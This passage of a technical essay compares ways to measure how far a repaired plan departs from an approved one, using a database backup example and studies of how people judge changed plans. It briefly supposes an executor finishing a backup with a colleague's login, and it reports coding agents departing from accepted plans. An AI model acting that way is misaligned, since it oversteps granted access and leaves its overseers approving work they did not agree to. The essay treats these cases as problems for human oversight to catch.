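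Tracking every fact in the model can dilute the differences that matter. Abdelwahed and colleagues explain that their two delivery plans can look similar when compared by states only if few of the tracked facts concern trucks. The same dilution would affect the database plan. If the list grew to a hundred facts and the 94 added ones were true throughout both plans, OUTSIDE's position-by-position score would fall from 0.242 to 0.010. SPLIT would score 0.150 and PURGE 0.159, almost entirely because of the penalty for the seventh step, and the loss of the logs would barely affect the scores.

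At the other extreme, Abdelwahed and colleagues propose a measure based only on the goals and the steps at which a plan achieves them. OUTSIDE reaches both goals on the original schedule, so its distance from the approved plan would be zero. PURGE and SPLIT would tie because each is one step late.

*Generating Diverse Plans Using Quantitative and Qualitative Plan Distance Metrics* notes that general-purpose distances need little preparation but can miss differences that matter to users, while domain-specific distances are more useful but may take a lot of work to build. For an approved plan, the approver's record already contains much of that work. The list of facts to compare should include those that must not change and any others the executor is allowed to alter.

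Weights can then separate a serious change from a minor one. The formula for *d* uses the sum of the facts' weights instead of the number of facts. If "data held by an outside company" has a weight of 10 and every other fact has a weight of 1, OUTSIDE's position-by-position score rises from 0.242 to 0.754. That fact is false throughout SPLIT and PURGE, so their scores stay the same and OUTSIDE becomes the largest repair.

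Giving extra weight to a fact that is normally true makes states that share it look more alike. A weight of 10 on "logs kept" raises PURGE's distance from the approved plan to 0.888, as intended, but lowers OUTSIDE's to 0.075, because the logs are present in both OUTSIDE and the approved plan. Even without weights, the outside copy counts for 1/3 just after the service stops and only 1/6 at the end, when more facts are true. Adding up the weights of the facts that differ, without dividing the sum, avoids both effects. The outside copy then counts the same at every step, however much weight the logs have.

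### Steps, hours and the worst moment

Counting states by step gives a two-second switch as much weight as a three-hour copy. Suppose a full backup takes two hours, copying takes three, and everything else takes almost no time. If vault A had room, moving the backup to just after the service stops would leave the action count and the causal links unchanged. It would change only the state after step 1, so the state measure would give a distance of 0.111. Comparing the plans minute by minute would give 0.2, because the service would be down for two hours when it should be running. If the backup took twenty hours, the step-based distance would still be 0.111, but the time-based distance would be 0.435.

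Using clock time also removes SPLIT's apparent delay if each half backup takes an hour. Its states then match the approved plan's throughout, without any stretching, so its distance is 0. On the same assumptions, OUTSIDE scores 0.2 and PURGE scores 0.5, which is the same order that alignment gave. Using clock time requires estimates of how long each action takes, but an approver who worries about downtime will want those anyway.

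An average can also hide a short, serious departure. If a sixty-step repair makes customer records public for one step, and that state differs from the approved one by 1/4 while the others match, the average distance is only about 0.004. The maximum distance is 1/4 however long the plan is, but it ignores duration, so exposing the records for one step scores the same as exposing them for all sixty.

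Neither option deals properly with a brief state that has permanent consequences. Suppose OUTSIDE ended with the outside company deleting its copy. "Data held by an outside company" would be false again, and the distance would stop growing, though the in-house approver's contract would already be broken. Tracking a fact about history, such as "an outside company has held the data", fixes this. Once true, it stays true, so the difference lasts to the end of the plan. The audit approver doesn't need such a fact for the logs, which matter only at the end.

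### When the path itself matters

Trajectory distance suits approvers who care about what happens during the plan, such as downtime, data exposure or breaches of physical safety limits. A tank may exceed its safe pressure for a minute and still end the day in exactly the planned state. Comparing final states would better suit an approver who only wants the service running by morning.

Often the approver doesn't need to know how different the path is, only that it never crosses some line. It is clearer to state that line as a condition on the path. Nguyen and colleagues mention PDDL3, a version of the standard planning notation in which people can write preferences about the whole sequence of states. The useful conditions for the database plan are simple enough to write in English:

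- In every state, no outside company holds the data.
- The service is never stopped for more than four hours in a row.
- Traffic doesn't switch until a backup exists.

OUTSIDE breaks the first condition at step 1, so for the in-house approver it is no longer in *W*, the set of plans that work, however few other changes it makes. If exposure were instead counted in the distance, a repair could offset a little exposure by making fewer other changes. With the conditions in place, the distance only has to choose among repairs that meet them.

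A condition on states covers only the moments that the model represents. In the database model, the outside company holds the data once the backup has finished, but in reality it holds part of the data as soon as the upload starts. If the executor checks the condition only after each action, an upload that fails halfway could expose thousands of records without producing a forbidden state. The model should therefore treat the company as holding the data from the moment the upload begins.

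### When the predicted states are wrong

All these scores are computed from predicted states, so an error in the model can change which repair is smallest. Suppose the model includes the space that the deletion frees in vault A but omits the removal of the logs. PURGE's predicted states would then be the same as SPLIT's, and both would have an aligned distance of 0. This error doesn't affect the action count, which doesn't use effects, but the action count ranks PURGE first even when the model is correct.

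Mistakes early in a plan distort the score most because they carry forward. A missing effect at step 1 makes every later state wrong until some action corrects it, while the same mistake at the last step affects only one state. The executor should therefore compare the actual state with the predicted one after each action, at least for the facts on the approver's list. *Plan Commitment* (Babli, Sapena and Onaindia, 2023) attributes plan failures to gaps between the expected and actual context. A gap that doesn't stop the plan still matters, because the distance that justified the repair may no longer be right. But checking after the action is too late for the logs. Before an action that nobody can undo, the executor needs to test it on a copy or consult a person who knows what it does.

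The approver may also have predicted a different path from the executor's. Kulkarni and colleagues allow a person's model of a robot to differ from the robot's own in the preconditions, effects and costs of its actions. They describe a self-driving car that changes lanes with a sharp, precisely calculated manoeuvre. This may be the best choice given the car's sensors and steering, but a passenger who judges it by their own driving could find it reckless. The two models may also diverge during a job. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* uses the example of search and rescue, where a person and a robot may start with the same model and the robot then learns more through its sensors.

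An executor can reduce the problem by showing the approver the predicted values of the tracked facts along with the plan, and saving those values. If the executor later corrects its model, it should recalculate the approved plan's path before scoring a repair, so that the distance doesn't mix changes in the plan with changes in what the executor knows. If the recalculated path differs from the saved one, the executor should also tell the approver, who may have approved a plan that would never have produced the predicted values.

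## Comparing outcomes and broken commitments

Outcome distance compares only the states in which two plans end. Its simplest version compares only the goals, and by that measure all three repairs score 0.

A plan belongs to *W* only if it reaches the goals, so a distance based on the goals alone is 0 for every candidate, and the executor may pick any of them. Comparing goals helps distinguish plans only when no plan can reach all the goals and the executor has to propose one that reaches some.

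### Comparing final states

Patrón and Birch compare whole final states. They write each state as a row of ones and zeros, one digit per fact, and count the positions where two rows differ, which is the Hamming distance. Dividing this count by the number of facts gives a share between 0 and 1. The rows below list the six tracked facts in their original order: logs kept, data held by an outside company, backup exists, service running, data on new server, traffic on new server.

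| Plan | Final state | Fact that differs | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved plan | 1 0 1 1 1 1 | – | – |
| PURGE | 0 0 1 1 1 1 | Logs kept | 1/6 |
| OUTSIDE | 1 1 1 1 1 1 | Data held by an outside company | 1/6 |
| SPLIT | 1 0 1 1 1 1 | None | 0 |

SPLIT is the minimal repair. PURGE and OUTSIDE tie, and arithmetic can't settle whether losing old logs is worse than giving another company the data. The audit approver would give more weight to the logs, and the in-house approver to the outside copy. The Jaccard distance breaks the tie, with 1/5 for PURGE and 1/6 for OUTSIDE, but only because a fact that becomes true enlarges the divisor. As with trajectory distance, SPLIT is no longer ahead if "restoring needs two vaults" is added to the list, since all three repairs then score 1/7.

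A related measure, from Pozanco and colleagues, counts the facts that differ between the state before a plan starts and the state after it ends. They call the total plan disruption. In their example, a truck has to deliver two packages. Two equally short plans achieve this, but one leaves the truck at a package's destination and the other returns it to where it started. The first plan changes six facts and the second changes four. This difference matters if the truck's starting place is a depot. The measure assumes that any change the goals don't require is unwanted.

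That assumption suits a plan made from scratch better than a repair. By this count the approved database plan has a disruption of 3, for the backup, the data and the traffic. SPLIT also scores 3, while PURGE and OUTSIDE score 4. The ranking of these plans matches the Hamming distance. But if the model leaves out the rule that switching traffic needs a backup, as in the earlier discussion of causal links, a plan that skips the backup scores 2 and looks better than the plan the approver accepted. Skipping the backup counts as a change of 1/6 when measured from the approved plan's final state. The approver agreed to some changes that aren't goals, so an executor should use the approved result as its reference point.

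### When the result is uncertain

These comparisons assume that each plan has one definite result, but SPLIT's disadvantage is better described as a risk. The backup will probably never be needed, but if it is, two vaults have to work instead of one.

Suppose 5% of switches fail and need the backup, and each vault has an independent 2% chance of being unreadable. With one vault, the chance of losing the database is 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1%. With two vaults, the chance that at least one is unreadable is 1 − 0.98², or 3.96%, so the chance of losing the database is about 0.198%. Comparing the most likely final states doesn't reveal this difference in risk, because in both plans the most likely result is that nothing goes wrong.

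Suppose also that the outside company has a 0.5% chance of leaking its copy, and that there is a 30% chance that somebody will need the old logs. The approver rates the three bad results on a common scale: 10 for missing logs, 500 for a leak and 1,000 for a lost database.

| Repair | Bad result | Increase in its chance | Rating | Expected extra harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PURGE | Logs missing when needed | 30% | 10 | 3.00 |
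| OUTSIDE | Customer data leaked | 0.5% | 500 | 2.50 |
| SPLIT | Database lost | 0.098% | 1,000 | 0.98 |

SPLIT adds the least harm, although that harm is no longer zero. The ranking is sensitive to the estimates. If the chance of anyone needing the logs is 5% instead of 30%, PURGE falls to 0.50 and becomes the best repair. The executor is poorly placed to estimate that chance, but the audit approver knows it is close to 100%.

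The table counts only increases in risk. If the outside company's vault were more reliable than vault A, OUTSIDE would lower the chance of losing the database. A distance in the strict sense would count this improvement as a departure from the approved plan, and few approvers would want it counted that way.

### Mixing steps and results

Patrón and Birch thought that comparing actions alone missed too much, so they combined it with a comparison of final states. Their score, plan proximity, is

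*PP* = 1 − *a* × *D*ₚ − (1 − *a*) × *D*ₛ

*D*ₚ is the ordered action count divided by the plans' summed lengths, and *D*ₛ is the Hamming share from the table of final states. The weight *a* lies between 0 and 1. Patrón and Birch suggest a default of 0.5 but add that the right value depends on the environment. Identical plans with identical results score 1, so the minimal repair has the highest score.

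| Repair | *D*ₚ | *D*ₛ | *PP* at *a* = 0.5 | *PP* at *a* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PURGE | 1/13 | 1/6 | 0.878 | 0.887 |
| OUTSIDE | 2/12 | 1/6 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| SPLIT | 3/13 | 0 | 0.885 | 0.862 |

At the default weight, SPLIT beats PURGE by less than 0.01. The two are level when

*a*/13 + (1 − *a*)/6 = 3*a*/13

Solving this gives *a* = 13/25, or 0.52. Above that value, PURGE wins and the logs are lost. The audit approver's record rules out PURGE, so the relevant comparison there is between OUTSIDE and SPLIT. OUTSIDE loses 1/6 at any weight, so it beats SPLIT when SPLIT's loss, 3*a*/13, exceeds 1/6, or when *a* is above about 0.72.

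It is hard to see how an approver could choose between weights of 0.50 and 0.55, because few people have an intuition for trading a share of steps against a share of facts. The result also depends on how many facts are tracked. With *m* facts, PURGE is the minimal repair when *a* is above 13/(13 + 2*m*), which is 0.52 for six facts, 0.48 for seven and 0.06 for a hundred. At the default weight, going from six facts to seven by adding an irrelevant one that is true throughout every plan, such as "the test server is running", is therefore enough to make PURGE the minimal repair.

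Plan proximity is still more informative than an action count for comparing planning programs, which was its original purpose. For an approval rule, it is safer to keep the two parts separate. The executor can first reject repairs that change a protected fact, then choose among the rest by the number of changed steps.

### Keeping commitments instead of keeping the plan

Similarity to the old plan may be the wrong goal. Tewari credits Cushing and Kambhampati with arguing informally in 2005 that the usual reasons for preserving a plan's structure depend on the presence of other agents. If they are right, the distance between plans is an indirect measure of the trouble a change would cause those agents, and it would be better to measure that trouble directly.

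The standard example is a traveller whose friend is waiting in Las Vegas. Talamadupula and colleagues list several commitments besides the meeting that the original booking may have created, including a non-refundable fare already paid and a deadline for reaching Los Angeles. Changing the plan puts each of these at risk separately.

Suppose the airline cancels the traveller's second flight, from Las Vegas to Los Angeles. One repair keeps the first flight and takes an earlier connection, which leaves before the friend gets to the airport. It replaces one flight, so its action distance is 2. Another repair moves both flights to a different airline and keeps the long stop. Its action distance is 4, but only this repair keeps the meeting. If the first ticket was expensive and non-refundable, though, the traveller might reasonably choose the first repair and apologise to the friend.

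To handle such trade-offs, Talamadupula and colleagues turn each commitment into a soft goal, which a plan may miss but is penalized for missing. The best plan has the highest net benefit, which is the rewards it earns minus both its penalties and the cost of its actions. They prefer soft goals because commitments differ in importance, and the only plan still possible may break one. If every commitment were a hard goal, *W* could easily be empty.

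In the database example, let each action cost 1. Breaking the audit approver's promise to the auditors carries a penalty of 40, and breaking the in-house approver's promise to the customers carries a penalty of 100.

| Repair | Cost of actions | Total for the audit approver | Total for the in-house approver | Total with both promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PURGE | 7 | 47 | 7 | 47 |
| OUTSIDE | 6 | 6 | 106 | 106 |
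| SPLIT | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If the list includes only the audit approver's promise, OUTSIDE wins because it is one step shorter. If it includes only the in-house approver's promise, PURGE ties with SPLIT. Penalties protect only the promises on the list, so SPLIT is the clear choice only when someone has collected both approvers' promises.

Setting a penalty for breaking a commitment also allows the executor to break it whenever the savings exceed the penalty. At a penalty of 100, an executor would break the contract with the customers to save 101 steps. That may be acceptable for a meeting between friends, but a company can't normally treat a contract this way. Commitments that the approver would never trade for savings should remain conditions on *W*, and only the others should have penalties.

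Ordinary planners can handle soft goals, which a plan may leave unmet at a penalty. Keyder and Geffner (2014), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, showed how to rewrite a problem with soft goals as one in which only actions have costs. Ordinary planners did better on the rewritten problems than specialised planners did on the originals. The same method works for penalties on conditions to avoid.

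Pozanco and colleagues use a version of it to limit disruption. Once a plan reaches its goals, the planner must go through the facts one at a time. If a fact has its starting value, the planner can take a "collect" action with no penalty. If the value has changed, the planner must take a "forgo" action, which incurs the penalty. For a commitment, the planner would check whether the promised fact holds.

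Checking only at the end would miss an outside copy that the company later deletes. Pozanco and colleagues also describe a quicker version that counts each change as it happens, which they present as an approximation that can overstate disruption. In the approved database plan, for example, it would count stopping the service even though the plan restarts it. For the in-house approver, though, counting reversed changes is an advantage, because the outside copy would still count after the company deletes it.

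### Similarity as another kind of commitment

The scheme can also represent similarity to the old plan. For each action in the old plan, Talamadupula and colleagues add a fact recording that the action has run, and a soft goal that penalises a new plan if that fact is false. In the database example, OUTSIDE and SPLIT would each receive one penalty for omitting the backup to vault A. PURGE would receive none, since these penalties apply only to dropped steps. An added step incurs only its normal action cost in the model.

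For causal links, they add a goal for every fact that the old plan's actions produced. The goal doesn't depend on which action produces the fact or which later step needs it, so the rewritten problem is less strict than a full comparison of links. All three repairs produce everything the approved plan did, including a backup, so none of them would be penalized. This happens to suit an approver who wants a backup and doesn't care where it comes from. A plan that skipped the backup would be penalized, even if the model omitted the rule that the switch needs a backup.

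A single planner can therefore weigh a broken commitment against an unfamiliar step. The main difficulty is setting the rewards and penalties, as the 2013 experiments illustrate. Talamadupula and colleagues gave each ordinary goal a reward of 500 and a penalty of 1,000, and each old action a penalty of 1,000. Missing a goal thus lowers a plan's score by 1,500, while dropping two old actions lowers it by 2,000, so a planner would leave a package undelivered rather than replace two steps of the old plan. An approver would presumably want the opposite, so the original goals should remain hard constraints when the scheme is used for repairs.

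The experiments used two standard planning problems, one about flying passengers between cities and one about drivers, trucks and packages. In the first experiment, the researchers removed facts from the starting state, removed goals, or did both, then solved each altered problem with and without the similarity goals. In the second, they randomly removed up to four facts and two goals at a time, making three altered versions of each problem. Even tiny changes to the starting state could make a problem unsolvable, so they also ran versions in which only the goals changed.

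The researchers compared the net benefit of the resulting plans. This comparison couldn't establish whether similarity is worth having, because the similarity goals carried penalties and no rewards, so adding them can only lower the best possible net benefit. The paper describes two experiments that would have addressed the question. One would extract commitments automatically from the old plan and compare a planner that keeps them with one that keeps the new plan similar to the old. The other would raise the number of commitments step by step and track the effect on net benefit. The first was still under way when they wrote the paper, and their planner, Sapa Replan, couldn't handle enough soft goals for the second.

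### Can one measure stand in for another?

Three of the same researchers made a direct comparison the following year. In *The Metrics Matter!*, Talamadupula and colleagues simulated a warehouse in which forklifts take packages from shelves, transports carry them across a grid, and packagers wrap them. A new plan is needed when a package falls off its carrier, or when a carrier breaks down and a tow-truck has to take it to a garage. The 48 problems ranged from 1 to 12 packages, with four random versions of each size.

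The planner SGPlan5 solved each problem under three sets of instructions, with a limit of 90 minutes: find any plan that worked, keep as many of the old actions as possible, or keep as many commitments as possible. A commitment was any of four facts from the old plan: a forklift holds a package, a package is on a transport, a tow-truck is towing a carrier, or a package has reached a packager. Each broken commitment added a penalty of 1.

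| Instruction | Planning time | Similarity to the old actions | Commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any working plan | Shortest, by orders of magnitude | Worse than the similarity method | A poor substitute for aiming at them |
| Keep old actions | Very long, even on small problems | Best | Generally the most broken |
| Keep commitments | Much longer than for any working plan | Worse than the similarity method | The method that aims at them |

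The similarity method produced the plans closest to the original whether the researchers counted only dropped actions or added ones too, so its poor record on commitments did not come from a failure to keep plans similar. Talamadupula and colleagues suggest two explanations. The few actions it changed may have been the ones that created the commitments, and an action it kept may no longer have fulfilled a commitment because the world had changed. For example, a forklift can drive to the agreed square on schedule and find that the package it was supposed to collect is somewhere else.

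This is the best evidence against using action distance to protect other people's arrangements, but its definition of a commitment is broad. A forklift holding a package in the old plan counted as a commitment, even if nobody would have minded another forklift holding it. The commitments also had no deadlines, so a new plan could keep one by making the fact true at any time, whereas the friend in Las Vegas would care about the timing. A test with fewer, more realistic promises might produce a smaller or larger gap.

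The paper also ties the way changes are counted to the reason for keeping the plans similar. If the purpose is to tell other agents about a change, only dropped actions count, since others may have planned around them. If it is to explain the change to a supervisor, added actions count too. The first rule doesn't work for the database plan. PURGE drops no actions, so under that rule there would be nothing to report, but the auditors urgently need to know about the step it adds.

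### Keeping the resources that others expect

A measure that penalizes broken commitments only works if someone knows what the commitments are. Babli and colleagues looked for a measure that works when agents share little information. They reason that other agents often rely on the things a plan uses, such as a particular van being in a particular city, so a repair should reuse the same things where it can.

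Their distance compares each action in the new plan with the most similar action in the old one. An object that appears in both actions counts as 1, a different object of the same type counts as 0.5, and a matching kind of action adds 1. The similarity is this sum divided by the number of distinct items in the two actions, and the distance is 1 minus the similarity. Loading a package, for example, involves a package, a driver, a truck and a location. If only the truck changes, the sum is 4.5 and there are six distinct items (the package, the driver, the location, the two trucks and the kind of action), so the distance is 1 − 4.5/6, or 0.25. The distance for the whole plan is the average over its actions.

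This measure can separate repairs that an action count treats as equal. In one of their examples, a truck becomes unavailable for a five-step delivery. One repair changes only the truck, and another changes the truck and the driver. Every step names a truck and a driver, so both repairs have an action distance of 10. The resource measure gives 0.270 for the first and 0.457 for the second.

A longer example shows why this could matter to another agent. The first agent plans to drive a van to a city and announces that it will be there at time 500. The second agent plans to take the van on to a village that trucks can't reach. Then the first agent's driver drops out, and the van turns out to be in a nearby village. Using a truck already on hand changes 10 actions, while fetching the van with a new driver changes 14. The truck is the smaller repair by the action count, but the second agent is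 left without a van and loses 368 units of time. Under the resource measure, fetching the van is the smaller repair, by 0.40 to 0.57.

Babli and colleagues ran 60 trials in three simulated domains, with two agents in each trial. The first agent's plan failed, and the researchers recorded how repairing it affected the second agent. Each cell below gives the figures for replanning from scratch, repair by action distance and repair by shared resources, in that order.

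| Domain | Second agent's failures in 20 trials | Second agent's average delay | First agent's average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 17 / 16 / 7 | 415.6 / 745.8 / 94.5 | 34.7 / 53.5 / 134.4 |
| Planetary rovers | 12 / 12 / 12 | 14.1 / 15.6 / 1.6 | 2 / 2 / 6 |
| Robots and locked doors | 15 / 15 / 0 | 333.3 / 333.3 / 0 | 20 / 20 / 65 |

Repair by action distance prevented almost none of the second agent's failures, and in the delivery trials it delayed that agent more than replanning did. Keeping shared resources helped the second agent in all three domains but gave the first agent a slower plan. In the rover domain, this approach prevented no failures, but the second agent recovered from them with little delay.

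These figures probably overstate how much the measure would help elsewhere. Babli and colleagues designed the domains so that one agent's repair could upset the other, and they note that where agents share nothing, the detours only waste time. Each method also ran on a different planning program, which may account for some of the difference. The result that transfers best is that staying close to the original plan's actions did not help the other agent, based on comparing the first two columns of figures in each cell.

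The resource measure selects a poor repair for the database plan. Suppose a backup names the database and a vault, the deletion names the logs and a vault, and logs and databases are different types. The outside company's vault then counts as half a match for vault A, because both are vaults. OUTSIDE, which gives the data away, is the minimal repair because it scores 0.063, against 0.107 for SPLIT and 0.114 for PURGE. The average covers only the new plan's actions, so dropping a step adds nothing to the score. A plan without any backup would score 0 if the model allowed it. Extra steps that resemble old ones can lower the average, and Babli and colleagues had to add a second search criterion that favours short plans.

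They suggest giving more weight to the objects that matter to other agents. That would help, but someone has to identify those objects, and a person who knows which ones matter could usually write down the commitments directly.

### Results reached by means the approver would refuse

Comparing outcomes and broken commitments doesn't account for how the executor reaches the outcome, and an approver may object to the method. Suppose the executor's own account can't write to vault C, so it makes the second half of SPLIT's backup with a colleague's login. Once it has logged out, the tracked facts are exactly as the approver expected and nobody else's plans have changed. Most approvers would strongly object to the use of the colleague's login, even though the outcome distance and the number of broken commitments are both 0.

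One reply is that the list can include the means as facts about history, such as "a colleague's login has been used". Talamadupula and colleagues do this mechanically by adding facts that record which actions have run. If every possible action had such a fact and no action were repeated, the number of these facts that differ at the end would equal the plain action distance. The difference between an outcome measure and an action measure is therefore the choice of facts.

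The reply works only for means that somebody thought to list. Counting actions often guards against unlisted means, because any unfamiliar step adds to the distance even if nobody foresaw it. But it fails here too. If the permitted action is "back up the second half to vault C", SPLIT has an action distance of 3 whichever login it uses.

An executor can do better by recording which accounts, permissions and outside services each step uses, and adding a fact for each one the approved plan didn't need. PURGE would add permission to delete files in vault A. OUTSIDE would add an account with another company. SPLIT would add write access to vaults B and C, plus a colleague's login if the executor used one. These additions give the approver a short list of means to accept or refuse, including ones nobody had thought to forbid, but they don't rank the repairs, since every repair has some.

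## Testing the measures against people's judgements

For the database plan, counting changed actions or causal links favours PURGE, while comparing final states, or sequences of states after alignment, favours SPLIT. We can't calculate which ranking an approver would agree with, so someone has to ask approvers. In the closest existing study, Kulkarni and colleagues tested whether the distance between a robot's plan and the plan people expected could predict how people judged the robot's behaviour.

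The main experiment used a simulated self-driving car. Twenty licensed drivers watched the car carry out its plans and marked each action as expected or not. Each driver's score for a plan was the share of its actions they marked as expected. The study used 40 plans for 16 driving problems and assigned four drivers to each plan. This produced 159 scores rather than 160 because one driver judged seven plans instead of eight. A smaller experiment used a robot that delivered drinks, parcels and electronic devices in an office. Two people judged each of its plans, which produced 40 scores.

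To calculate distances, the researchers also needed the plans that people expected. For the car, they asked the drivers eight questions about how it should behave and built a second model of the car from the majority answers. An expert wrote the second model for the delivery robot. The researchers compared each robot plan with the closest of the best plans in the second model, using the action, causal-link and state distances. They then fitted several statistical models to predict a plan's score from its three distances.

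| Statistical model | Variation explained, car | Variation explained, delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression (a weighted sum of the distances) | 54% | 31% |
| AdaBoost | 61% | 67% |
| Single decision tree | 75% | 40% |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 90% | 75% |

### What the fit shows

The 90% may not apply to new plans. Kulkarni and colleagues report the fit after training and don't mention holding back any plans to test it. A random forest can fit almost any pattern, including accidental ones. The car data contain at most 40 different combinations of distances, because each of the 40 plans has the same three distances for every driver who judged it. The gap between 54% and 90% could mean that people combine the distances in a complicated way, or that the forest partly memorised the 40 plans.

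A fair check is to hold back every plan for one driving problem, fit the model to the rest, test it on the plans held back, and repeat this for each problem. Holding back a random fifth of the 159 scores would not have been a fair check, because most of the plans in that fifth would also have appeared in the training data with other drivers' scores.

The study tested the whole method on new problems. A planner used the random forest to look for plans that people would find more expected, and new participants compared these with the lowest-cost plans. Ten people gave the forest-guided plans a higher average score on all 13 new car problems. Nine people rated plans for eight new delivery problems, and the forest-guided plans again scored higher. This is good evidence that the distances carry useful information. But the lowest-cost plans came from a planner that ignored expectations, so a planner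 guided by one distance might have done just as well. Kulkarni and colleagues didn't fit any of the three distances alone, so their results can't show which one tracks people's judgements best.

One of their examples shows where action distance fails. To change lanes, the car makes three small moves to the left and turns on its left signal. In one plan it signals before the moves, as expected, and in the other it signals after them. Both plans contain the same actions, so their action distance is 0. If a state records only the car's position and whether the signal is on, the plans differ completely after each of the first three steps and match after the fourth, for a state distance of 0.75. Causal-link distance reflects the change in order only if the model makes the signal a precondition for moving over. All 20 drivers said the signal should come first, but there would be no reason to include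 that rule in a model of the car's mechanics.

Scoring a repair by its share of expected actions also favours measures that count actions, because the score is itself based on an action count. If an approver marked only the new steps of each database repair as unexpected, PURGE would score 6/7, OUTSIDE 5/6 and SPLIT 5/7. The repairs would then rank in the same order as under action distance, even if the approver thought losing the logs was far worse than an extra backup step. A test of the measures should therefore have approvers judge each repair as a whole.

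### Expected plans and approved plans

Even a measure that predicted these scores perfectly might not predict whether an approval still holds. PURGE would surprise nobody in a company whose administrators delete old logs every month, but the audit approver never agreed to it. SPLIT might surprise the in-house approver, who had never heard of anyone dividing a backup, but the approval might still cover it because it allows any vault the company owns.

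People may also want an explanation of a plan that matches their expectations. *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) describes a mock search mission in which participants acted as a robot's outside commander. Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the robot's plan was the best one on their own map.

Surprise also depends on what else the robot could have done. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, model an observer who weighs several explanations of a robot's behaviour, including that the observer doesn't understand the robot at all. Surprising behaviour makes that last explanation more likely. On this account, a detour is more surprising if the robot passed over several better routes than if it had few alternatives, even if both detours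 are equally far from the expected route.

To test this, the researchers showed people two nearly identical maps with the same detour. One map allowed more routes to the goal. The 22 people whose answers counted rated the detour from 0 (completely expected) to 10 (completely surprising). Their average rating was 8.2 on the map with more routes and 7.6 on the other. The difference is small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). But if it holds for plan repairs, no formula that compares only the approved plan with one repair can fully predict people's reactions. For example, an approver might accept OUTSIDE as the only way to make a backup, but object after learning that the executor could have chosen SPLIT.

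### Similar steps and similar meaning

Abdelwahed and colleagues argue that the usual measures compare the structure of plans and can miss what a person would consider the real difference. In their example, two truck plans score only 0.25 for shared actions, but the researchers regard them as identical because the same things happen in the same order. Their own measure, based on when each goal is reached, gives the pair a similarity of 1.

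Another pair of fifteen-step plans uses exactly the same actions, so its action similarity is 1, but the two plans put three crates in their final places in a different order. Abdelwahed and colleagues consider these plans different. Their measure labels each step with the crate that reaches its final place at that step, or with an X if none does. The labels differ at 5 of the 15 steps, so the similarity is 1 − 5/15, or 0.67. Comparing states gives a similarity of 0.81.

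These examples show that the measures can disagree, but only the researchers, who also chose the pairs, judged which plans were alike. They acknowledge that whether such swaps count as identical is subjective. An approver who had vetted truck 0 might judge differently, and so might the in-house approver who sees one vault swapped for another. The pairs would be good material for a test with real approvers.

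### Recent studies of changed plans

Studies from 2025 and 2026 come close to testing whether people still approve of a plan after it changes. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 30 people plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. In one part of the study, participants chose a line of the plan, the language model rewrote the plan from that line on, and participants accepted or rejected the result. On average, they judged 1.38 of 2 revised plans correctly, against 1.52 for unrevised plans. Their trust in the planner was higher with revision, at 4.45 on a seven-point scale against 3.85. Neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that people may examine a revised plan less critically because they assume the revision fixed it.

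That study didn't test re-approval, because participants had not accepted the earlier version and were asked whether the plan was correct. It is still a useful warning about careless answers. In another part of the study, participants could earn a bonus for correct decisions, and an explanation told them whether the plan was right or wrong before they decided. They still got only 1.76 of 2 right on average. If people make mistakes about 12% of the time even when told the answer, a perfect measure won't match every choice.

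Developers who used Waypoint accepted plans after revising them. Felder and colleagues found that these developers were more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan than an ordinary one (3.88 against 3.38 on a five-point scale), but did not do significantly better on a quiz about the code and the plan. People can therefore be more willing to proceed when a plan is presented differently, without understanding it better.

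The agents' later work departed from 9 of the 51 requests that the researchers traced. In one case, a developer wanted the server to decide the order of a list, and the accepted plan ruled out setting it in the browser after the page had loaded, but the agent set it there anyway. Nobody showed the developers the finished work, so it's unknown whether they would have objected. Showing them the nine departures would have been a small test of re-approval. Felder and colleagues recommend asking for approval again when a plan's scope, assumptions or evidence change, which is reasonable, but their experiment didn't test it.

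Records of past approvals are a poor source of data for choosing a measure, though they may take less effort to collect. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites a report that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests. A program that always predicted "yes" would be right 93% of the time on such data, but it would not help to choose a measure. The study's own survey also found that 20.6% of respondents approve requests by default, and its interviews linked repeated approval to fatigue and deadlines. Refusals are ambiguous too, because a person may be rejecting one action or the whole approach.

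### A test with approvers

An organisation can run its own test with people who approve plans as part of their work. Each participant first reads a plan and approves it, as they normally would. After a break, the test continues as follows:

1. The participant learns what has gone wrong, and sees the approved plan next to one repair, with the repair's effects in plain words.
2. The participant answers one question: "Does your approval still stand for this plan, or should the executor stop and ask you?"
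3. The participant answers the same question about another repair.
4. If both answers are the same, the participant says which repair the executor should carry out if it can't reach anyone.

People choose between two repairs, and a measure predicts the choice correctly if it assigns the chosen repair the smaller distance. The question does not use words such as "closest" or "smallest", which could encourage people to count steps.

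Pairs on which all the measures agree can't help to choose between them. The repairs for the database plan give three pairs, with these predictions:

| Pair | Action distance | Causal-link distance | Trajectory distance, aligned | Outcome distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PURGE or SPLIT | PURGE | PURGE | SPLIT | SPLIT |
| PURGE or OUTSIDE | PURGE | PURGE | OUTSIDE | Tie |
| OUTSIDE or SPLIT | OUTSIDE | OUTSIDE | SPLIT | SPLIT |

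If 60% of approvers choose SPLIT over PURGE, trajectory and outcome distance match 60% of the choices on that pair, and the other two measures match 40%. None of the three pairs distinguishes action distance from causal-link distance, and trajectory and outcome distance differ only where one of them gives a tie. The test needs more pairs to distinguish these measures properly.

Two versions of OUTSIDE, both using the longer version of the plan that includes a test order, can separate action distance from causal-link distance. One moves the test order to the start, which changes a causal link but adds no action. The other leaves the order in place and adds a status message that no later step needs, which adds an action but no causal link. Action distance is smaller for the moved order, and causal-link distance is smaller for the added message.

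To compare trajectory distance with outcome distance, one repair can follow SPLIT and delete the old logs as its last step. Its states match the approved plan until the end, so its aligned trajectory distance is only 0.2, but its outcome distance is 1/6. Another repair can follow OUTSIDE and bring the backup home to vaults B and C as its last step. Its trajectory distance is 1.45 because the outside company holds the data for most of the plan, but its outcome distance is 0. An approver who worries about where the data has been should choose differently from one who worries about what is left at the end.

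These pairs concern one plan, so even a clear result might apply only to backups. A useful test includes plans from several kinds of work that the executor will do.

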